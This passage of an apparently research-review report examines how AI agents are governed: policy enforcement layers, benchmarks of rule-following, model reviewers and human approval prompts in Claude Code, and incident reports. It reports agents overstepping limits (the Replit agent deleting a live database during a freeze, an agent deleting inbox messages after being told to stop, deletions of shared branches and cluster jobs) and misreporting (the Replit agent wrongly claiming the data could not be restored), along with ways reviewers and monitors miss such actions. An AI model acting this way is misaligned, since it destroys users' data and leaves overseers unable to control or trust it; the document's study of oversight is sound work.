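The last three arrangements are forms of external enforcement, which the designers of KAoS advocated two decades earlier. However, a reviewing model's answer is much less certain than a KAoS guard's.

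*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that combines the operating system's information with more detailed rules. Tether runs each command in a throwaway layer on top of the real files and records its requests to the operating system. It translates the record into simple actions, such as read, copy, delete or upload, and compares them with the policy. If the policy allows them all, Tether applies the changes to the real files. If not, it discards the layer, so the spreadsheet would stay on the disk.

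Tether also tracks where sensitive data has gone. In one example, it allows an agent to upload a status report to an outside website, but refuses the same command after the agent copies a confidential inventory into the report. As a precaution, it treats data as having moved from one file to another whenever a script reads the first and then writes the second.

On two sets of coding tasks, Tether stopped every harmful run within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs. Its scope covers only harm that rules about files and networks can express. It excludes effects that Tether cannot trace, such as changes inside a database, and harm that depends only on meaning.

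*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes CUGA, an IBM agent for office work whose policies act at five points in a task. One kind of policy rejects a request before the agent starts to plan. Others add step-by-step instructions, attach warnings to tool descriptions, make the agent wait for a person's approval before running a risky tool, or format the final answer. In a demonstration, the first kind blocked a request to delete every contact in a customer database, and an approval policy held up the deletion of a whole database until a person confirmed it.

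CUGA's policies raised task completion rates by 15 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model, on two benchmarks of 27 and 26 tasks. Some of the gain came from advice, such as a warning that a data source was unreliable. Because the scores measure whether the agent completed tasks correctly, they are better evidence that good instructions help than that the agent followed its rules.

### What 21 products offer

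Wang, Li and Tian surveyed 59 academic papers, 26 security add-ons and 21 products as they stood in April 2026. Sixteen of the products let users set the agent's scope, such as the folders it may use. Fifteen ask for approval while the agent runs, and 14 accept written policies.

Eight of the academic papers proposed labelling data by how much an agent should trust it, and five proposed checking actions automatically against the user's original request. No product in the survey did either, though model-based reviewers have since become more common.

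Wang and colleagues also classified 14 "policy layers", which are separate mechanisms for written rules. One product may have several. They report that five of the 14 depend on self-compliance. The exact share is uncertain because they name only four of the five, and because their detailed list of 14 layers from 11 products includes only two that use natural language.

Wang and colleagues mainly argue that these layers offer natural language to users but reserve firm enforcement for developers. A user can write a rule in plain English, but it works only if the model obeys it. Rule engines and operating-system limits are much more reliable, but setting them up usually requires code, a specialised format or administrator rights. Wang and colleagues call this gap a "usability cliff" and say that users have no gradual way to move from one kind of control to the other.

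Their own classification suggests that the cliff is less steep than that. It lists four layers that end users write, and two of these are firmly enforced: a list of commands that Claude Code must not run, and settings that allow or forbid particular tools in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. Many users can also limit an agent's changes to one folder. The gap is widest for rules that depend on meaning, such as "don't delete anything I might still need". No setting expresses that rule, so the user has to rely on a model's judgement.

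The same rule can be a request or an enforced limit, depending on how the user sets it, and this affects how far she should trust the agent to follow it. A user who types "only change files in this folder" into an instruction file has made a request. One who sets the folder as the agent's scope may have made it impossible for the agent to delete files elsewhere. If the first user expects the second result, she trusts the agent too much, even though she knows its rules.

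The survey relied on public documentation, company blogs and similar sources. It shows which controls companies offer, but not how many people switch them on or how well they work. Wang and colleagues argue that human control must be more reliable than full automation because so many companies chose it independently. That is plausible, but companies may also offer approval prompts because they are easy to build, or because they make the user responsible for the outcome.

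### Writing rules, and having a model write them

AgentSpec, a language for rules about agents, shows what firm enforcement asks of a rule-writer. Each rule has three parts, shown here for the policy on the project folder:

| Part | What it specifies | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | The event that starts the check | The agent is about to delete a file |
| Predicate | The condition to test | The file is outside the project folder |
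| Enforcement | What happens if the condition is true | Block the deletion |

Because each rule has a trigger, the software need not test every rule at every step. The predicate can use details of the particular action, so the rule can stop one deletion and allow the next. The rule's writer can replace the block with an approval prompt without changing the rest of the rule.

This rule covers less than the user's original sentence, though. She wanted the agent to change nothing outside the folder, which rules out editing, moving and overwriting files there. Her plain-English sentence covered all of these without her having to think of them, but the rule needs a trigger for each.

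A language model could do this translation for her. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which the rules a model wrote for AgentSpec had a recall of 70.96%, meaning they covered that share of the cases they should have. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the model missed nearly 30% of the necessary constraints. On that reading, if a task involved five constraints and the gaps were independent, the rules would cover all five only 18% of the time.

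Missing prohibitions are most dangerous under a permissive default, where the user may believe she is protected. Recall does not measure whether rules block too much, or how many gaps a person would find on reading the draft. The number of gaps found matters because checking a list of rules is a different task from writing one.

### An agent's policy that can only narrow the owner's

An organisation may have one person responsible for its data and many others building agents that use it. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme with a policy for each side. The data owner's policy sets the most that any agent may do, and the policy for a particular agent can reduce those permissions but not add to them.

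The enforcing software sits between the agent and the data:

1. The platform identifies the agent, so the agent cannot choose which policy applies to it.
2. The software translates the tool call into an action, a resource, and the records and fields involved.
3. It permits the call, refuses it, or holds it for an outside decision.
4. If it permits the call, it narrows the request, for example by adding a filter or lowering the number of records.
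5. When the data comes back, the software removes forbidden records and fields and masks sensitive values before the model receives anything.

At each stage, the software combines the two policies by taking the stricter result. Suppose the owner of a customer database and the builder of an agent set these limits:

| | Owner's policy | Agent's policy | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Records per request | Up to 100 | Up to 500 | Up to 100 |
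| Fields | Name, city, email | Name, email, card number | Name, email |
| Deleting a record | Only with approval | Allowed | Only with approval |

The software takes the smaller of two numbers, the intersection of two lists, and the more restrictive of two decisions. These operations cannot give an agent more than the owner allowed, and their results do not depend on the order of the rules. Millstone and colleagues prove both properties, assuming that every call passes through the software and that the translation at step 2 is complete. These properties do not protect an owner who has set the limits too high.

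In 3,621 trials on imitation business systems, they compared agents that had no data-handling rules, agents with six rules in their instructions, and agents with both the instructions and the enforcement:

| Outcome | No rules | Instructions | Instructions and enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| The answer contained an exact protected value | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
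| The agent completed a forbidden change | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| At least one of these failures | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| The agent did what the user asked | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |

The instructions made the agents much more discreet in their answers but had little effect on what they read or changed. The first row is a somewhat unfair test of instructions, since an agent may not know a record contains a secret until it has opened it. The third row is a fairer test and the closest to the deletion of the spreadsheet. Instructions prevented about a third of the forbidden changes there, and enforcement prevented all of them.

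The fall from 79.1% to 60.9% partly reflects the policy working as intended. On 12 of the 71 tasks, the policy was supposed to refuse or hold the request, but the scoring counted these tasks as unfinished. Only five tasks needed no intervention, too few to show how often the software would interfere with ordinary work.

The researchers also tried having a second model review one agent's answers. With this review, 58.6% of trials had at least one failure, compared with none under enforcement, because the review came after the agent had read the data and made its changes. The result is not evidence against having a model review actions before they happen.

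Millstone and colleagues work for Redpanda, a data company that uses the same design in its own system. Their tests did not include real people approving held requests.

### Governing a robot while it moves

A robot's software cannot throw away a broken glass as Tether discards a layer of files. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, therefore propose checks that continue after an action has started. In their example, a person asks a mobile robot to fetch an object from a shared workspace:

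1. The robot's agent proposes a sequence of skills, including driving, finding the object and grasping it.
2. An admission check establishes whether each skill is one that the robot may use in this setting.
3. A policy guard then allows the particular action, modifies it, refuses it or passes it to a person. Because people share the space, it reduces the speed and force of the grasp.
4. While the robot moves, a watcher compares its sensor readings with the policy. Somebody walks up, so the software pauses the robot and alerts a supervisor.
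5. When the person has gone, the robot continues. If its grip becomes unstable, a recovery program moves the object to a safe position.

Being able to modify an action is valuable because the robot can still do its job, but more gently. A guard that could only allow or refuse actions would have to either permit a risky grasp or block it.

In 1,000 simulated trials, the checks before execution stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions. Two simpler designs that checked only before execution did equally well, but could not detect violations that began during a movement. The watcher detected 61.3% of these.

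We can learn little about real robots from that last figure, because it mostly reflects an assumption. The researchers gave the watcher a 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% chance of noticing a violation, depending on the setting, and made the four settings equally common, so the average chance was 60%. The watcher noticed only 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close, because it looked for people in just one of the four settings.

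The software also blocked every risky action that lacked the required human approval. But the test assigned approvals at random, so it measured whether the software enforced the approval requirement, not how well a supervisor decides what to approve. The KAoS robots of 2006 were physical machines, though they carried out simpler policies.

### Whether agents follow a company's policy

τ²-bench, a widely used benchmark, tests whether agents follow rules in customer service. An agent deals with customers of an airline, a shop or a telephone company, all played by a language model. It has the company's policy in ordinary English and tools that read and change the company's records. In some tasks, the right response is to refuse.

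Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, used the benchmark to test GPT 5.4 with two kinds of external check. PolicyGuard has a second model examine each change to the records before it happens. PolicyGuide turns the policy into a chart of required steps, such as identifying the customer, diagnosing the fault and obtaining consent. After each message from the customer, a second model finds the first step that the agent has not completed and tells the agent what to do next. The scores give the share of tasks in which the agent succeeded in all four attempts:

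| | Airline | Shop | Telephone company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent alone | 46% | 60% | 19% |
| With PolicyGuard | 58% | 61% | 20% |
| With PolicyGuide | 62% | 61% | 61% |

The large gain at the telephone company makes sense, because its policy has many steps that must happen in order. The small gain at the shop was not statistically significant.

An agent can get better at avoiding forbidden changes without getting better at completing permitted ones. The agent alone succeeded in all four attempts on 75% of the airline tasks where policy ruled out a change, and PolicyGuard raised this to 100%. Where policy permitted a change, the figure was 19% with or without PolicyGuard. PolicyGuide raised it to 35%, but scored 92% on the tasks where policy ruled out a change.

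Kang and colleagues also put the chart into the agent's instructions and removed the second model. The agent then did no better at permitted changes in any of the three businesses, and at the shop its score fell from 56% to 31%. This is some of the clearest evidence that putting a long procedure in an agent's instructions is not enough to make the agent follow it, though the evidence comes from one model.

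Checking the final state of the records can also miss broken rules. For 40 telephone tasks, two of the researchers independently worked out which steps the policy required and in what order. Among the runs the benchmark counted as successes, the agent had followed every required step in only 35% without PolicyGuide and 63% with it.

PolicyGuide's checks cost about $0.40 per conversation. A language model makes them, so their advice is usually right but not guaranteed to be.

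### When the evaluators disagree

A company running an agent usually lacks the correct answers that a benchmark has for each task, so it may ask a language model to read the conversation and judge whether the agent did well. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared this method with benchmark scoring on 2,160 τ²-bench conversations with two models from 2025. The judge and the benchmark agreed on only 56.2% of them.

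The judge was consistently lenient. It gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it assessed the same conversation twice, and it passed 92% of the conversations that the benchmark failed. A company that relied on the judge would have concluded that its agent was working well.

In a sample of 120 conversations, Im and a colleague confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a change it should not have made. The judge passed all 11, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, passed six of them. When Im gave GPT-5.6 Sol the policy document, it failed all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations in which the agent had done everything right.

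A simple program caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one had happened. It could hardly have missed them, because Im counted only changes that the task did not call for. The program could still be useful to a company that can specify in advance which requests should lead to a change.

Im also tested whether checks during the conversation would prevent forbidden changes. Without the checks, these changes occurred in 11.1% of conversations. In the full version, a second model examined each proposed change, the agent had up to two chances to revise a rejected one, and the software blocked any change that still failed. This had no statistically significant effect on the rate of forbidden changes.

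The records suggest that this happened because the second model received only the first 800 characters of each message. In one conversation at the shop, the order's status came at about character 950, so the second model rejected a legitimate change five times and the customer never got the change. About 59% of the shop's tool results were longer than 800 characters. The reviewer of the spreadsheet's deletion would also lack information it needed if its input left out the folder.

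Im did not fix the fault and rerun the test, so the result shows only that this particular check failed. Kang and colleagues' second model did help on the same benchmark, but it was more capable, received the whole conversation and had a record of completed steps. The two studies used different agents and measured different outcomes, so comparing them cannot show which of these advantages mattered most.

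The policies themselves are part of the difficulty. When Im and the colleague separately judged whether an agent had complied with the policy document, they agreed in 65% of cases at first, and in 74% after narrowing the definition of compliance. None of the main automatic evaluators matched their final verdicts more often than a rule that labeled every conversation compliant. If two careful readers disagree about what a document requires, its authors have to clarify it before software can enforce it.

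### Tests without users

No real user took part in any of these tests. The researchers used language models to play the customers, mock systems to hold the data, and random numbers to decide whether the robot's actions were approved. They also prepared or checked the rules themselves, so the people responsible for the rules understood the software that would apply them. This is common in the field. Wang and colleagues found 13 papers on written policies, and in none of them were ordinary users expected to write the policies.

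Tests with simulated customers also don't show what happens when users lose patience. A shop assistant whose agent wrongly refuses five legitimate changes may loosen the rule or turn the check off, and then the check's accuracy in a test no longer matters. A check that catches slightly fewer errors but rarely blocks legitimate changes might protect users better over a year.

No one measured whether users know how strictly the product enforces their rules, either. Researchers could ask users to set up a policy for their own project folder, predict which of 20 proposed actions the product would stop, and then run those actions on a copy. The difference between the predictions and the results would show how well users' trust in the policy was calibrated. It would also show whether users who write instructions in plain English overestimate their protection more than users who choose settings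 from a menu.

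## Approving and interrupting agents: records of use, a controlled test and incidents

Companies that run agents can see from their records how people supervise the agents during ordinary work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers its coding agent, Claude Code, from late 2025 to early 2026. It measures how often people let the agent act without approval prompts and how often they interrupt it.

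### What changes with experience

People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced people also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it for about ten sessions. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

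People both approve more actions automatically and interrupt more because, once they switch off approval prompts, they can correct the agent only by interrupting it. When they approve each action, they can correct the agent by refusing a prompt, so they rarely need to interrupt. Switching the prompts off therefore moves corrections from the count of refusals to the count of interruptions.

This change is unlikely to explain the whole rise. Suppose that people's habits within each mode stayed the same and that sessions in both modes had the same number of turns. For interruptions to rise from 5% to 9% as automatic approval rose from 20% to 40%, people would have to interrupt 21% of turns in automatic sessions and only 1% in the others. A gap that wide is possible, but Anthropic suggests two other causes: experienced users attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and they have learned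 when to step in.

A rival explanation is that the persistent users were different from the start. People who gave up early never reach 750 sessions, so they drop out of the comparison. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from their first week. Researchers could separate the two explanations by following the same people over time and comparing their early sessions with those of people who later left.

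A survey of 203 developers gives the rival explanation some support. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked developers how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. People differ in how much they delegate, but a single survey cannot show whether they differed before they gained experience.

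People also interrupt agents for reasons other than safety. When Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had received enough help to carry on alone. The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% suggests that people stay involved, but it does not show that they stop dangerous actions more often.

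### Approving plans and approving single actions

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company thinks the high approval rate for prompts suggests that many people click without reading, a habit known as approval fatigue.

The rate alone cannot prove this, because most requests are for safe, routine commands. Suppose five of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A careful user might refuse all five, plus 25 others because she would prefer a different approach. A careless user who refused 30 at random would stop an average of 0.15 dangerous requests. Both would approve 97% of requests.

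People's settings are more informative. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Users chose to start a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that skips permission checks and shows no prompts.

People probably scrutinise plans more because plans contain the decisions they want to make themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and estimated that people made 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. An agent that prompts them about a single command is asking them to reconsider something they have already delegated. People also see a plan before the work starts, when it is easy to change.

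The 39% rejection rate shows that people engage with plans, but not that they reject the right ones. Many rejections may be requests for a different design. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people who read an agent's plans recognised very few of the flawed ones.

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents on live websites in four ways. Problematic actions were less common when supervision centred on a plan, but planning did not improve people's success in stopping such actions to the same degree once they became visible.

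People may also need to check the work between the plan and the final result. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming at intermediate points reduced task completion time by 13.54%, and that 81% of participants preferred this approach. This suggests that a few well-placed checks can save more time than they take, but it does not show that people would use them to stop a harmful action.

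### A dangerous command among harmless ones

A better test of attention is to plant a request that people ought to refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it.

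Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of a person. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the reviewer blocked 937 (89%). The published counts also show how far their decisions overlapped:

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

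The testers caught only 5% of the commands that the reviewer missed, so adding their refusals to the reviewer's would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person checking every action is therefore a weak backup for the reviewer, at least when they work as these testers did.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate did not change. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and Anthropic does not explain how it chose when the dangerous command appeared. Fatigue is only part of the problem, because even early in a session testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Some may not have understood the command, and others may have trusted the agent or seen no reason to care.

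The most serious limit on the result is that the testers, like most participants in the laboratory experiments, had little at stake. Developers working on their own projects would probably refuse more often. However, low stakes do not easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because the stakes were the same throughout the session.

The test also measured only one kind of error, letting a dangerous command through. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 actions from the company's own staff. That version also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

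In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) does not clearly authorise the agent to overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic accepted that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. The planted-command test suggests that few people review so carefully, but it does not show how the reviewer compares with people who do.

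### What developers say about their own approvals

Independent studies, which rely on self-reports, also find that many developers do not read every permission request. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, one of whom said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." They then surveyed 115 practitioners. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default.

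In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. If they do, they should catch more dangerous commands than their overall carelessness suggests. But people may not notice when their attention slips. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found in a preliminary study of 12 people that users were often unaware of their lapses in oversight.

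Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes do not necessarily review its actions as carefully. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 105 developers carefully reviewed most or all of the code, but 61% of them often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code can't replace reviewing the actions well, because an agent can read a password or delete a database without leaving any trace in the code it delivers.

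Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew of a security or privacy incident, or of a worrying practice, were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who did not (70% against 43%). The difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about incidents probably does not cause carelessness. People who delegate more may hear more about what goes wrong, in ways the adjustment did not capture.

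Anthropic interprets its usage records as a sign that experienced users replace approval with active monitoring. Wu and colleagues did not find that developers who gave agents more autonomy made up for it in the habits they measured. These developers tended to approve more actions without close review, and they used no more safeguards than others. Only 20% of all the developers logged or audited what their agents did. The two findings do not strictly conflict, because people who skip approval prompts may still watch the agent work, and 57% of the developers said they watched its output and stepped in when needed.

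When users intervened, they usually did so to keep the agent on task. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than requested (51%). Only 34% reported intervening because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command, so even attentive users may get little practice in recognising dangerous commands.

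*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) drew on interviews with 17 experienced developers and found that the developers also set limits in advance, planned with the agent, monitored it live and reviewed its work afterwards. A developer who approves actions carelessly but has already restricted the agent to a copy of the data may be safer than one who reads every approval prompt while the agent works on a live system.

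### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. On the severity scale of 0 to 10, deleting rows from a live company database counted as 7.

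Harm of at least that severity, which the user had not explicitly requested, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

This comparison has an advantage over the experiment because real people had their own work at stake, but it is much weaker evidence of cause.

The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, with serious harm in 63 of them. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automatic ones, including all the harmful sessions in each mode, the results would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. A difference in flagging could also hide part of auto mode's advantage. Readers cannot tell from the published percentages which happened.

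The other is that users chose their own mode. Anthropic advises users to review actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems. Users who follow this advice will manually approve their most dangerous work, in which mistakes are more likely to be severe. Auto mode would then look safer even if it had no effect.

The company that designed both comparisons sells the agent and wants people to use auto mode. It hired a vendor for the experiment and published the counts, including its reviewer's 116 misses, which makes the result easier to assess. It also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, test the reviewer with artificial attacks. The reviewer's miss rate on these fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. But no independent group has yet repeated the planted-command test with developers working on their own projects. A trial that randomly assigned real users to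 the two modes would be even more convincing.

### Fixed rules, then the reviewer, then the person

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. It has since become the built-in starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). An action goes through several checks:

1. Fixed rules come first. As Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains, a rule that denies an action or explicitly requires a prompt takes effect before the reviewer sees the action.
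2. The software allows actions that cannot change anything, such as reading files, and edits inside the project folder, which users can inspect and usually undo. It also follows users' narrow permissions, but sets aside those broad enough to let almost any command through.
3. The reviewer examines the rest. It first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about the actions it has flagged.
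4. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job, or asks the user.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns to manual approval.

The fixed rules serve the same function as a KAoS guard, and the reviewer handles cases that depend on meaning. Because the rules are applied first, the reviewer cannot make an exception to a firm prohibition.

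In tests of the earlier version, the quick stage of review alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real cases of overreach. Adding the careful stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its earlier actions. This keeps the agent from persuading the reviewer to approve an action, but it also removes useful evidence. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked the job up or made up its name. In Anthropic's tests of overreach, the reviewer still did better without the explanations and results.

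Electric Elves took decisions back from people who did not answer in time. Auto mode does the opposite, returning decisions to people when its reviewer repeatedly blocks the agent's actions. Chance errors should rarely cause this, because if 0.4% of harmless actions are wrongly blocked, it would take about 5,000 of them to produce 20 wrongful blocks. A return to manual approval therefore usually means that the agent keeps attempting something doubtful or that the reviewer keeps misclassifying the same request.

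The person must then decide whether the agent or the reviewer is wrong, perhaps after hours of work she did not watch. She may pay more attention because prompts have become rare, or she may have lost track of the task. Anthropic has not reported how well people make this decision. When the agent runs with nobody available to answer, the software ends the session.

Some companies keep certain decisions with people from the beginning. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out, and a manager at Garner Health does not let auto mode approve messages to other people. Anthropic published these accounts to promote auto mode, so they are not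 a fair sample of its users. Still, they show a sensible way to divide the work, with people saving their attention for actions that affect others or are hard to undo.

### Rules that mostly say "ask"

People could avoid many prompts by deciding in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether such rules also give better protection. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assistant's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

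One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model allowed eight actions and passed ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model review | Own rules |
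| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Excessive actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Excessive actions approved when participants were asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group with its own rules had the weakest protection. After adjustment, its rate of blocking excessive actions was 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that approved everything. This difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference between the group with its own rules and the model review group did not.

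The rules were weak because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Only 15 excessive actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule, while participants approved 133 themselves. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked two excessive actions and no necessary ones, 23 of 35 people chose "ask". That was reasonable, because they could not know in advance what "never" would block.

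It is less clear why they approved more than the other groups. People who object strongly to an action may have chosen "never", so those who still saw prompts may have been more willing to approve. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the group as a whole allowed 60% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Writing rules may have reassured people that they were protected. After the initial random assignment, Yan also recruited some participants only for the group with rules, so the groups may have differed slightly from the start.

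Not every approval in this experiment was a mistake. Almost everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, a call the task had not requested but many travellers would welcome. Reading bank transactions is a more obvious intrusion, yet 15 of the 23 people whose rules led to a prompt approved it. The participants had no real money or privacy at stake.

Yan's participants who had to approve or refuse every action refused 60% of the excessive ones, far more than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. The two tests differ in many ways, including how many requests people saw and how clear those requests were. Yan's participants saw only 18, each in plain language that named the data, recipient or amount involved. Anthropic's testers had to recognise danger in a technical command, sometimes after dozens of harmless ones. Fewer and clearer prompts might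 therefore make people better supervisors, and a direct comparison could test this.

Participants reported a strong sense of control in all three groups. KAoS's designers hoped that people who could set an agent's rules would have good reason to trust it. Yan's results suggest that people can feel in control even when their rules determine very little.

### Incidents

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, a maker of software development tools. He had declared a "code and action freeze" to prevent changes to the live system, but the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

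The freeze was an instruction, so it depended on the agent following it. No enforced ban prevented the agent from changing live data during development. Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion to settings that gave the agent write access to the live system during development work.

Lemkin could not have stopped the deletion because the agent never asked for his approval. An enforced approval prompt might well have let him stop it, since any request to change data during a freeze would have stood out. Replit's remedies relied less on his attention. The company separated development databases from live ones, improved its tools for undoing changes, and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

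The agent also told Lemkin, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's own documentation described a way to undo database changes. Lemkin eventually recovered the data by hand, although an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), describes the loss as permanent. The agent's statement that it had "panicked" is no more reliable than its advice about recovery, because it was text that a model generated when someone asked what had happened, rather than a record of why it had happened.

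Yan recounts a case from 2026 in which an AI safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. Both instructions worked only if the agent followed them. An enforced prompt before each deletion would have given her a chance to refuse. She also needed a stop control outside the agent that could end the program or cut off its access to her mail.

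A less dramatic case comes from Anthropic's internal records. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent found branches on the shared server that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. No rule required the agent to confirm deletions on the shared server.

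A person could have stopped this deletion, but an ordinary approval prompt might not have helped much, because it would have shown a command to delete branches, which is what the user had asked for. A better prompt would have shown that the branches were on the shared server and that colleagues might be using them.

Another session at Anthropic had already run for a long time when the agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The automated reviewer flagged the commands before they ran. A person could also have refused them, but only by noticing them late in a long session, and at that stage in their own sessions the testers were approving about 95% of dangerous commands.
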